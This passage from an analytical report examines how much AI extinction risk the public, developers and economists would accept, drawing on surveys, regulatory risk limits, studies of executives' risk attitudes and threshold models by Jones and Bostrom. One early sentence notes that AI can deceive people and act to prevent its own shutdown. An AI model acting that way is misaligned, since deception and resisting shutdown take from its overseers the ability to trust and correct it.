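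Bryson Gillette also found that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about current AI capabilities, 72% were in the most cautious group on superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. But the quiz awarded points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who had followed the AI safety debate would do well on it, so the quiz measured concern about AI as well as knowledge.

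People who work with AI were more permissive. About 52% of AI and machine-learning workers supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group Bryson Gillette lists, compared with 39% of daily AI users. The AI workers were probably a small part of the sample, and few would have been at frontier companies. They also supported heavily regulated development more than any other approach, so it is hard to know how seriously to take their support for unrestricted development.

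### Experiments on extinction

Psychologists have studied attitudes to extinction more carefully than pollsters have. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all participants thought extinction was worst, but only about a quarter thought the difference between losing 80% and losing everyone was greater than the difference between losing nobody and losing 80%.

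That share rose to about three-quarters when the researchers told participants that humanity would otherwise have a very long future, better than the present in every way. So respondents to a survey about AI might accept less risk if it mentioned future generations, even if they felt no differently about the danger to themselves. A developer who constantly thinks about humanity's long-term future and a voter who has never considered it may have different losses in mind when they talk about extinction.

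In *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked Americans how likely extinction was this century and how likely it would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median estimate was 5%, but people thought the chance would need to be about 30%. Someone may refuse to create a new danger without wanting to put an existing one ahead of hospitals and schools, so the 30% figure isn't the level of risk people would accept. But it does suggest that most people don't think a small chance of extinction outweighs everything else, although one might assume they do from the 94% who want AI to be as safe as flying.

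No well-known survey asks people to name the highest chance of extinction from AI that they would accept for a stated benefit. SARA's question tests only one value. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked voters to estimate the risk and say how fast they wanted AI to develop, but not what chance of extinction they would accept. Comparing each voter's two answers would still give some indication of their tolerance. For example, a voter who put the chance of extinction at 5% and wanted faster development would appear to have a high tolerance, unless they believed that faster progress made the world safer.

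### Self-driving cars

Researchers have measured a threshold for acceptable risk from self-driving vehicles, a more familiar form of AI. Insurance Journal's *How Safe Must Driverless Vehicles Be to Be Accepted?* (2018) describes a study by Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu, who surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin in China. The researchers showed half the respondents a series of death rates for human-driven vehicles and the other half a series for self-driving ones. For each rate, respondents chose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

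Respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which would prevent 75% to 80% of road deaths. Liu, Yang and Xu proposed this as the standard for a tolerable risk. Half of the respondents would accept a risk from self-driving cars of about one death a year per two million people. Actual traffic risk worldwide, 17.4 deaths a year per 100,000 people, was 350 times as high, so they proposed a hundredfold improvement as the standard for a broadly acceptable risk.

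The two results together suggest that people also set an unrealistically strict limit for ordinary driving. If the factor of four to five comes from comparing the two groups' answers, as the design implies, then the people who judged human drivers wanted roads 70 to 90 times safer than they are. People continue to drive anyway, so an abstract question about deaths can evidently produce a much lower threshold than the risk they accept in practice.

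The gap between the risk limits for self-driving and human-driven cars is more trustworthy than either limit alone, since any general tendency to give strict answers would affect both groups. It suggests that people demand more safety from a machine than from a human driver doing the same job. The study used a convenience sample from one city, so the exact factor shouldn't be applied elsewhere. The same comparison can't be made for superintelligence, because there is no human-operated version whose extinction risk could be used as a baseline.

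### Regulators' limits

Regulators can't leave "safe enough" undefined, so they have set numerical limits for many kinds of hazard.

| Rule | Limit | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on aircraft systems | One in a billion per flight-hour | Each type of failure that would be catastrophic |
| FAA rules for rocket launches | One in a million per launch | Death or serious injury of any one member of the public |
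| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission safety goals | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | Early death of an average person living near a plant |
| US Environmental Protection Agency policy on toxic air pollutants | About one in 10,000 over a lifetime | Cancer in the most exposed person |
| International guideline on DNA-damaging impurities in medicines | One in 100,000 over a lifetime | Cancer in a patient who takes the medicine for life |

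The nuclear goal works out to about one in two million a year, because roughly one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year when the commission adopted the goal in the 1980s. By coincidence, half of the Tianjin respondents would accept the same level of risk from self-driving cars.

These numbers reflect more than what the public would tolerate. The aviation limit started from the industry's own record of about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Failures in the aircraft's systems caused around a tenth of those accidents, so regulators allowed new designs one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed an aircraft might have about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally, which left one per billion hours for each. Engineers could show that their designs met this limit because they had decades of data on how often parts failed, but nobody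 has a comparable record for superintelligence.

Regulators also consider the benefit. The guideline on impurities doesn't apply to medicines for advanced cancer, where patients have much more to gain and less to lose. The myeloma patients who would risk dying from their treatment made the same kind of judgement.

The superforecasters' estimates imply an annual chance of death from AI of about one in 14,000, which is just within the British nuclear limit on individual risk of one in 10,000. The AI experts' estimates imply about one in 1,900, which is far above the limit. On the superforecasters' estimates, a technology could therefore meet this limit even with a 0.38% chance of killing everyone this century.

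It would pass because the limit was written for hazards that kill people in small numbers. Rules for large accidents are much stricter. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams, aims for an average of no more than one death per thousand years from each dam. A dam whose failure would kill 1,000 people should have at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year. For a hazard that would kill 8.2 billion people, the same formula would allow a yearly chance of about one in eight trillion.

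The British limit and the dam guideline were not meant for extinction, and they differ by a factor of about 800 million when extended to it. Basing a threshold for AI on existing regulation first requires deciding how much worse it is for everyone to die at once than for the same number of people to die separately.

### Voluntary and imposed risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr found that, for similar benefits, the public seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. He calculated deaths per hour of exposure for activities that people choose, such as skiing, hunting and smoking, and for hazards they can't easily avoid, such as those of electricity generation. He estimated the benefits from what people spent on an activity or what it added to their income.

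Starr also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit. If that held for AI, someone who expected half as much benefit as Amodei does would accept only an eighth of the risk. Differences in the benefits that researchers and the public expect could then produce a very large gap between the risks they would accept. But Starr fitted his curves to a handful of activities, and when Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed his data in 1975, they found quite different relationships.

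A deeper criticism is that Starr assumed society had reached an acceptable balance of risk and benefit through trial and error. Smokers may not have known how dangerous smoking was, and people who lived beside a power station may have had nowhere else to go. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked 76 people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought many existing risks were too high, which suggests that people can put up with a danger without finding it acceptable.

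Fischhoff and colleagues found that people tolerated more risk when it was voluntary, but also when it was familiar, well understood or under their control. Slovic later emphasised dread and the potential for catastrophe, which often accompany imposed risks and may explain much of the effect that Starr attributed to choice. All these explanations suggest that people would be less tolerant of the risk of AI catastrophe, because most people can't opt out of it, nobody understands it well, and it could kill everyone.

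This complicates any comparison with developers. An engineer who joins a frontier company has chosen to accept the risk, unlike their neighbour. If Starr was even roughly right, the same person might state a much higher threshold as an employee than as a neighbour, so a gap between the two groups wouldn't prove that reckless people go into AI. Researchers could test this by asking developers how much risk they would accept from a rival's system, which they don't control. A developer who would accept a 10% risk from their own company but only 0.1% from a competitor would have an ordinary dislike of imposed risks and a favourable view of their own work.

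### Whether using AI contradicts the strict answers

Sceptics can point out that the people who demand such safety keep using the technology. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, carried the subtitle "Americans' AI use increases while views on it sour", and Bryson Gillette found that 46% of American adults used AI tools at least weekly. Similarly, drivers who say they want roads dozens of times safer still drive, so the risk people say they would accept can be far lower than the risk they take.

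Using a chatbot reveals very little about how much catastrophic risk someone would accept, because one customer's subscription has practically no effect on the chance of extinction. The customer is in a similar position to A, the employee who would build AI even with a threshold of zero. If millions of customers cancelled together, they might slow the companies down, but no single customer can arrange that.

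Some of the apparent contradiction also comes from treating the public as a single group. Of the Americans most cautious about expert-level AI, 30% have never used AI tools, while 40% of those most in favour of building it use them daily. In SARA, the most common answer to what stops people from using AI was privacy (57%), followed by distrust of the companies that make it (32%). People seem to decide whether to use AI mainly based on concerns like these, which have little to do with how much extinction risk they would accept.

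A better reason to doubt the strict answers is that respondents didn't have to give up anything real. Support for making AI safer might fall if it meant losing a medical treatment or a pay rise. The half of Australians who refused a 1% risk did have to turn down 20 more years of life, but only hypothetically.

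## Personal attitudes to risk among founders, executives and AI supporters

People who refuse a 1% risk from AI may be cautious about everything, or only about AI. Researchers can distinguish the two by measuring how willing a person is to take risks unrelated to AI. The same measures could show whether AI developers are unusually willing to take risks in general, whatever they think of the technology.

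### How researchers measure attitudes to risk

A common measure of risk attitude is a single question asking people how willing they are to take risks in general, from 0 ("not at all willing") to 10 ("very willing"). Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Individual Risk Attitudes*, used it in a representative survey of about 22,000 people in Germany. To test whether the answers matched behavior, they visited a separate representative group at home and offered them lotteries that paid real money. People who called themselves willing to take risks tended to gamble more.

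Lottery questions state the odds. In one, people choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so someone who takes the guaranteed money probably dislikes the risk itself. An answer on the 0-to-10 scale is harder to interpret because it may partly reflect how much risk a person thinks there is. For example, someone may call themselves bold simply because they seldom notice danger.

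In other questions, people imagine having a job that guarantees their present income for life, and decide whether to swap it for one with an even chance of doubling their income or cutting it by a third. By varying the possible loss, for example to a half, researchers can find the point at which each person refuses, much as the cancer studies did with the risks of treatment.

Dohmen and colleagues also asked separately about risk-taking in driving, money, sport and leisure, careers and health. People who took risks in one area tended to take them in the others, but the correlation was far from perfect, so someone who takes risks with money may still drive carefully.

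### Willingness to take risks and support for AI

In *Support for AI Development* (2026), Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, asked Americans the 0-to-10 question and how much they agreed with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." They rated their agreement on a seven-point scale, which Jones scored from −3 to +3. Jones recruited 11 people a day through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and had 8,551 respondents between April 2024 and May 2026.

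Each extra point of willingness to take risks was associated with 0.203 points more support for AI (95% confidence interval 0.189 to 0.218). Over the full 0-to-10 scale, that is about 2 points, the distance between a neutral answer and "agree". The gap between men and women was much smaller, at 0.67 points.

This correlation doesn't show that willingness to take risks makes people support AI. Men supported AI more than women did, and in Germany they also reported more willingness to take risks, so sex could explain part of the link, though probably not a large part. If men scored one point higher on willingness and the answers had a standard deviation of about 2.5, sex would account for at most 0.03 of the 0.203 correlation. An interest in new technology could matter more, because people who like trying new things may call themselves risk-takers and also expect more from AI.

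Support for AI can also change while people's attitudes to risk presumably stay much the same. Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 daily estimates to 0.46 in the last 30. Risk attitudes could explain that fall only if Americans' average willingness to take risks had dropped by about 2.6 points out of 10 in two years, which is hard to believe.

The question also did not specify a danger. Some respondents wrote about a machine takeover, others about losing work, and a growing number mentioned water or electricity, so the correlation may have little to do with catastrophe.

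An experiment on AI and jobs gives somewhat stronger evidence that attitudes to risk matter. For *Explaining Women's Skepticism toward Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023, according to Caltech. Women scored 4.87 and men 4.38 on a ten-point scale of whether generative AI's risks outweigh its benefits, according to NDTV. Participants then read about a company adopting generative AI, and the researchers varied the probability of a net benefit to its workforce, PsyPost reports. Magistro told Northeastern University (2026) that when women were certain about the effects on employment, "the gender gap in support for AI disappears".

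The researchers gave participants the probability, so differences in participants' own estimates should have mattered less than in an ordinary poll. The experiment therefore comes closer to measuring risk tolerance. But caution can't be randomly assigned, so the experiment can't prove that it causes the gap between women and men. The researchers think women's greater exposure to the risks of AI also explains part of that gap.

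### Chief executives and founders

No published study appears to have given these tests to the staff of frontier AI companies. The closest evidence is about executives and founders in general.

For *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions* (2013), Graham, Harvey and Puri gave psychological tests to chief executives and finance chiefs in the United States and abroad. They found that chief executives were much more tolerant of risk than ordinary people of similar age in a 1997 study by Robert Barsky and colleagues. Companies with more risk-tolerant chief executives also made more acquisitions. The tests took place at one point in time, so they can't show whether bold people become chief executives or the job makes them bolder.

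Chief executives were also unusually optimistic. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business reported in *Study: CEOs Are More Optimistic, More Open To Risk* that 80% of chief executives in the United States counted as "very optimistic", compared with 65% of finance chiefs. So a chief executive who approves a gamble that others refuse may think the risk is lower, rather than be willing to accept more of it.

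Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and Musk puts it at 10% or 20%, both well above the 5% median among AI researchers, so the leaders of AI companies don't seem to be typical optimists. They may instead be optimistic that their own company will build AI more safely than its rivals.

Kerr, Kerr and Dalton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members*, found signs of such confidence in founders. In 2017, they invited 5,645 people to take a survey at a centre that rents offices to start-ups, law firms and large companies' research labs in Boston, Cambridge and St. Louis. Of these, 1,334 took part, and the analysis covers 999. Founders believed more strongly than ordinary employees in their ability to complete tasks and in their control over their own lives. A founder with those traits could easily conclude, like the hypothetical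 employee A, that stopping would be more dangerous than building, without being any more tolerant of risk.

But founders were also more tolerant of risk. Respondents rated how much they enjoyed taking risks in general and with money. As a reward for completing the survey, they then chose between a $5 gift card and an entry in a draw for a $2,000 one. An entry was worth $2 on average.

| Group | Share of the sample | Risk tolerance compared with other employees |
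|---|---|---|
| Founders | 18.5% | 22% to 41% higher |
| Chief executives and other leaders who were not founders | 13.5% | 13% to 24% higher |
| Employees who had filed for a patent | 11.8% | 5% to 16% higher |
| Other employees | 56.2% | Comparison group |

The ranges cover the three measures, and the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and several other differences. The percentages come from survey ratings and choices, so a founder who scores 41% higher wouldn't necessarily accept a 41% higher chance of catastrophe.

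Employees with patents, the closest group here to the engineers at frontier companies, differed only modestly from their colleagues. Kerr and colleagues also found little correlation between the personalities of a firm's leaders and those of its employees. A bold founder may therefore have a fairly ordinary staff, which is another reason to consider Musk or Altman separately from their employees.

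The gift-card choice is a useful check on people's self-ratings, but the stakes were tiny. Among respondents who rated their general willingness to take risks at 8 or more, 71% chose the draw. So did 59% of the others, even though they were giving up $5 for a draw worth $2. Losing $5 hardly matters, so people who are cautious about anything important can still enjoy a small gamble.

Other research disagrees about whether founders are unusually willing to take risks. Wayne Stewart and Philip Roth combined 14 studies in 2001 and found that entrepreneurs were more inclined to take risks than managers. John Miner and Nambury Raju found the opposite in 2004, using 14 other studies that measured attitudes indirectly rather than by asking people. The same year, Hongwei Xu and Martin Ruef compared Americans who were starting businesses with the general population and concluded that the entrepreneurs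 were more averse to risk. They suggested that people start companies for independence and a sense of identity and put up with the risk, which could also be true of AI founders.

### Groups that see less danger

Some people do things that look risky to others because they see little danger in them. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports a telephone survey in which 1,512 Americans rated 25 hazards, including nuclear power, smoking and pesticides in food. White men rated every hazard as less risky than white women did. Among respondents who were not white, men and women differed significantly on only one hazard, which makes a biological explanation for the sex difference unlikely.

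The difference came from the 246 white men who gave the lowest ratings. The other 370 white men had the same average as everyone else. The 246 were richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents, and had different views about who should decide on risks.

| View | The 246 white men | All other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent | 31.7% | 20.8% |
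| Government and industry can be trusted to manage technology's risks | 48.0% | 31.1% |
| Future generations can take care of themselves when facing risks from today's technologies | 64.2% | 46.9% |
| The public should not vote on issues such as nuclear power | 28.5% | 16.7% |
| Residents should not have the authority to close a nuclear plant they think is badly run | 50.4% | 25.1% |

The hazard ratings are risk estimates, so a company full of such men would have many employees like B, who builds because the danger seems tiny. The first row of the table is closer to a measure of tolerance, because respondents were judging a risk described as very small that nobody had agreed to, though they still had to decide what "very small" meant. Northeastern University notes that men hold most of the powerful positions in technology firms, but that doesn't show how many of them think like these 246.

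Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested the "white male effect" with a new national survey in *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000). White men again differed from other groups in how they perceived risk, though the pattern was more complicated than the first study had suggested.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005) surveyed 1,800 Americans for *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* and concluded that sex and race affected how people perceived risk only in combination with their views about how society should work. White men who favoured hierarchy and self-reliance were the most sceptical of dangers from activities on which their own status depended. The researchers later called this "identity-protective cognition" in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*.

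An AI developer's status depends on AI, so the theory predicts that developers will dismiss warnings about it. Huang's comparison of AI to a microwave oven fits this prediction, but Hubinger and Amodei don't, unless warning about AI has become a source of status among their colleagues.

The pattern also varies between countries. Olofsson and Öhman (2015), in *Vulnerability, values and heterogeneity*, found that sex made less difference in Sweden than in the American studies. Swedish men rated familiar hazards and dreaded ones lower than women did, but rated hazards under people's control higher. So even a consistent finding about American men might not hold for the international staff of a frontier company.

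#### How experts and lay people judge hazards

Perceptions of risk also vary with occupation. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) compared how several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League's members ranked them 22nd.

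The experts' rankings largely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year. Lay people could estimate yearly deaths reasonably well when asked, but their idea of "risk" also included whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. In Science News' *Risky Business*, Slovic says that "defining risk is thus an exercise in power", because the definition determines which remedy looks best.

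Nuclear power had killed few people, so experts who judged its risk by deaths worried less than the public did. Judging AI by expected deaths has the opposite effect, because the superforecasters' estimates work out to about 600,000 deaths a year. An AI researcher who accepts those estimates can't dismiss the public's fear by saying that people are ignoring the number of deaths, but could still be more hopeful about AI than the public, as Pew Research Center (2025) found AI experts to be.

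### Who joins and who stays away

Because staff choose where they work, AI companies could differ from the public even if working there changed nobody's mind.

Suppose that 1,000 engineers could work on frontier AI. Half of them think it carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and half think 20%. In each half, equal numbers would accept a risk of up to 2% and up to 25%. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody else would build the technology, so the engineers' work adds all of the risk. Each engineer joins if their estimate is no higher than the risk they would accept.

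| Risk estimate | Acceptance threshold | Engineers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 250 | Join |
| 1% | 25% | 250 | Join |
| 20% | 2% | 250 | Stay away |
| 20% | 25% | 250 | Join |

The 750 engineers who join have an average estimate of 7.3%, compared with 10.5% among all 1,000. Their average threshold is 17.3%, compared with 13.5% for the whole group. The company's staff are therefore, on average, less worried and more tolerant of risk than the pool of engineers it hired from.

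When engineers who find the risk unacceptable stay away, worry and risk tolerance also become linked among those who join. Only half of all engineers who put the risk at 20% would accept a risk that high, but all of those inside the company would. If real companies worked like this, an employee's high p(doom) would be good evidence of a high tolerance for risk, as critics tend to assume.

But some people join because they are unusually worried. Suppose 100 of the 250 who stayed away decide they could make the technology safer from inside. They believe their work reduces the risk, so they join even though they would accept only a 2% risk. The company then has 350 employees who put the risk at 20%, including 100 with a low tolerance. If many of the unworried engineers also preferred to work on something else, the company's employees could end up more worried than the group it hires from.

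Some evidence supports this, since Altman was already warning about AI's threat to humanity before he co-founded OpenAI. Resignations over the danger have the opposite effect, because they leave the remaining staff slightly less worried on average. Nobody has counted how many people each process affects.

Hiring could also favour bold people at AI companies that pay partly in shares. Graham and colleagues found that cautious chief executives received more of their pay as salary and less as bonuses, shares and options. They argue that firms prefer to hire less cautious managers, all else being equal, because cautious people require higher total pay when part of it is uncertain. The effect at AI companies was probably stronger when they were small, because a well-paid job at Google DeepMind or Anthropic now carries little financial risk.

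Selection can also affect which companies exist. A cautious founder may decide not to start one, and when several groups decide independently whether to develop a technology, it goes ahead if even one of them is willing.

### Risking money and risking other people's lives

Even a thorough study showing that AI executives were bold investors would not establish how much catastrophic risk they accept. A founder who puts their savings into a start-up mainly risks their own comfort, and the investors have agreed to share the loss. Extinction would kill people who never agreed to the risk and had no stake in the company.

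Cain and McKeon found that companies tend to be riskier when their chief executives hold a private pilot's licence, which suggests that people who take physical risks for fun also take more risks in business. But pilots and shareholders have chosen their risks, so the finding doesn't show that these executives would also impose more risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

People may also be more careful on behalf of others than for themselves, as the physicians in Kennedy's cancer study were. But the Spanish oncologists accepted more risk than their patients did, so we can't assume that professionals will be cautious.

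The 1994 question is still the closest to a direct one about imposed risk. The 246 white men saw unusually little danger and trusted experts unusually strongly, but about two-thirds of them did not agree that society may impose even a very small risk on people without their consent.

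## Calculations of how much extinction risk is worth taking

Two people can be equally cautious and still accept very different risks, because one has more to gain or less to lose. Economists and philosophers have weighed such gains and losses to calculate how much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify.

### The threshold formula

Suppose a person's future is worth G if AI succeeds, S if nobody builds it and D if it kills everyone. If p is the chance that it kills everyone, building it is worth (1 − p) × G + p × D on average. That is at least as good as S when

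p ≤ (G − S) / (G − D)

The right-hand side is the person's acceptance threshold, which equals what they would gain from success divided by the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes.

Years of good life are a convenient unit, with death counted as zero. Someone who expects 40 more years without AI, and 60 with it if there is no disaster, has a threshold of (60 − 40) / (60 − 0), or one third. Someone who is old or ill might expect only 10 years without AI and the same 60 with it. Their threshold is 83%, because they would lose only 10 years in a disaster.

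Concern for other people usually lowers the threshold. If the first person counts the loss of their descendants as equal to losing another 100 years of their own life (D = −100), the threshold falls to 12.5%. If they also expect AI to improve their descendants' lives, and value that at 20 years, the threshold rises to 22%.

| Person | S | G | D | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years left, AI adds 20 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 33% |
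| 40 years left, AI adds 1 | 40 | 41 | 0 | 2.4% |
| 10 years left, AI adds 50 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 83% |
| 40 years left, AI adds 20, cares about descendants | 40 | 60 | −100 | 12.5% |
| The same, but descendants benefit too | 40 | 80 | −100 | 22% |

All five people are equally willing to take risks, since each accepts any gamble that improves their prospects on average. Their thresholds in a survey would still range from 2.4% to 83%. If developers expect more from AI than the public does, the two groups' thresholds could differ for the same reason.

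Most real people are more cautious than these five. Under the formula, someone with 40 years left should be indifferent to a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or ends it immediately, but few people would accept it. One way to represent this caution is to value a lifespan at its square root, so that each extra year is worth less than the one before. The first person's threshold then falls from 33% to 18%, and the threshold of the person with 10 years left falls from 83% to 59%. So a cautious person with little time left can still accept much more risk than a bolder person with decades to live.

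The formula doesn't fit the Australian survey well, since half of the respondents refused a 1% risk even when offered 20 more years of life. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% threshold implies a D of about −1,940, which means that losing everyone else would matter as much to them as losing nearly 2,000 years of their own life. A few people may feel that way, but others probably doubted the promised benefits or objected to anyone taking such a risk with their lives.

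### Growth, longer lives and extinction

The best-known economic calculation is by Charles Jones of Stanford (not the sociologist who surveyed Americans about AI). Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster economic growth. He measures how good a year of life is with a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is a person's consumption, and γ (gamma) determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. The constant ū sets how much better life is than death, which has a value of zero. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value.

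To set ū, Jones uses the common estimate that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, the function becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. A year of life is then worth 6 at today's consumption, 6.5 at twice that, 6.9 at ten times as much, and never more than 7.

This ceiling is why Jones gets low thresholds. Even infinite wealth would raise the value of a year only from 6 to 7, so the threshold formula gives (7 − 6) / 7, or 14%. But consumption would grow by 2% a year even without AI, which would raise the average value of a year without AI to about 6.5 and halve the acceptable risk to 7%.

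| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% a year and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is infinitely valuable, and society should accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values of γ above 1.

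Longer lives matter much more than wealth when γ is 2 or 3. In this model, a second century of life is worth about as much as the first, apart from the discount for coming later, whereas a second car adds less than the first. If AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk increases to more than a quarter. So two people who agree about AI's effect on the economy could still have very different thresholds for acceptable risk if they disagree about whether it will slow ageing.

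In a simpler version of the model, society can use AI for as long as it likes, with 10% growth and a constant risk of extinction each year. If the yearly risk is 1% and γ is 1, society should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. But if the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop immediately for either value of γ. Jones made up the two yearly risks for illustration. The results show how a small difference in risk estimates could lead two people with identical preferences to opposite decisions.

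Jones also points out that poor people would be more willing than rich people to gamble for higher living standards. With γ at 2, and ignoring ordinary growth, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a 29% risk of extinction for infinite wealth, while someone who consumes ten times the average would accept only 1.4%. If developers cared only about consumption, their high pay should make them more cautious than the public.

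Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. When Jones gives future years more weight, with γ at 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. A developer who cares a lot about humanity's long-term future could therefore be very cautious or accept a level of risk that would alarm most people.

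In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would think extinction worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the thresholds. He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. After correcting the code in 2025, Houlden found that pausing was the best choice in some additional cases.

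Someone could accept a 5% risk of extinction as better than no AI and still want to pay a great deal to reduce it to 4%. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk would be justified even with no concern for future generations.

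### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument from longer lives much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Much of his earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future, but this paper takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, so Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

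He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. The threshold formula then gives (1,400 − 40) / 1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be one third, as in the first example above.

With so much to gain, moderate concern for descendants has little effect on the threshold. A D of −100, which lowered the first person's threshold from 33% to 12.5%, lowers this one only from 97% to 91%. Impatience has a larger effect, and the threshold falls to about 44% if people value each future year 3% less than the one before.

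The 97% figure also assumes that the only alternative is never to build superintelligence. Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make it safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year reduces it by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year and lose their 80% chance of a very long life, which lowers the average person's chance by about 2 points. The two effects nearly cancel out, so the best delay is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting reduces it by 5 points, while deaths during that year lower the average person's chance of a very long life by only about 1.25 points, so the best delay is more than nine years.

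In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That is effectively the acceptance threshold when waiting is possible, and it depends on how quickly safety research progresses. Bostrom's assumptions imply these thresholds:

| Yearly fall in the risk while people wait | Highest risk at which launching now is better than waiting |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1% of its current level | 69% |
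| 10% of its current level | 19% |
| 50% of its current level | 3.4% |

Anyone who quotes the 97% as the risk worth accepting therefore assumes that delay achieves nothing. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a complete system to study. He suggests moving quickly to that point, then pausing for perhaps months or a few years before full deployment. He doesn't treat this as a policy recommendation, partly because a badly designed pause could make things worse.

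Bostrom also observes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than those who are young and comfortable, if they consider only their own interests. This would tend to make well-paid young engineers more cautious than the public, unless they expect much more from the technology.

#### Replies to Bostrom

Critics mostly objected to what Bostrom left out. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years doesn't include, such as a world they understand or the world's survival. Another commenter, habryka, called the person-affecting perspective "sociopathic" as a basis for society's decisions. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked humanity's whole future on a tiny chance of immortality.

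Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the perspective as the whole truth, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Habryka agreed that governments don't value future people as highly as present ones, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

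One commenter tested how much the results depend on ignoring future people. He supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years. By then the risk would have fallen to about 6%, and people alive today could still expect about 1,000 years of life. The effect is large because, while safety is improving, waiting a few more years barely reduces such a long life expectancy. This small change in assumptions therefore undermines Bostrom's case for haste, even for people who care mainly about themselves.

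The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that people would recognise their own preferences in the calculation. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. The Australian survey partly supports him, although it offered only 20 more years of life. Häggström also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

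Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers humanity as a whole. Waiting has a downside here too, because other dangers could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

### Private gains and shared losses

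A company's owners may accept more risk than would be good for everyone, because they receive a large share of the gains and bear a tiny share of the losses. Suppose an ordinary person and an AI company's founder each have 40 years left to live. Successful AI would be worth one extra year of life to both of them, and the founder would also gain money, power and fame worth another 20 years. The highest extinction risk worth taking would then be 2.4% for the ordinary person and about 34% for the founder.

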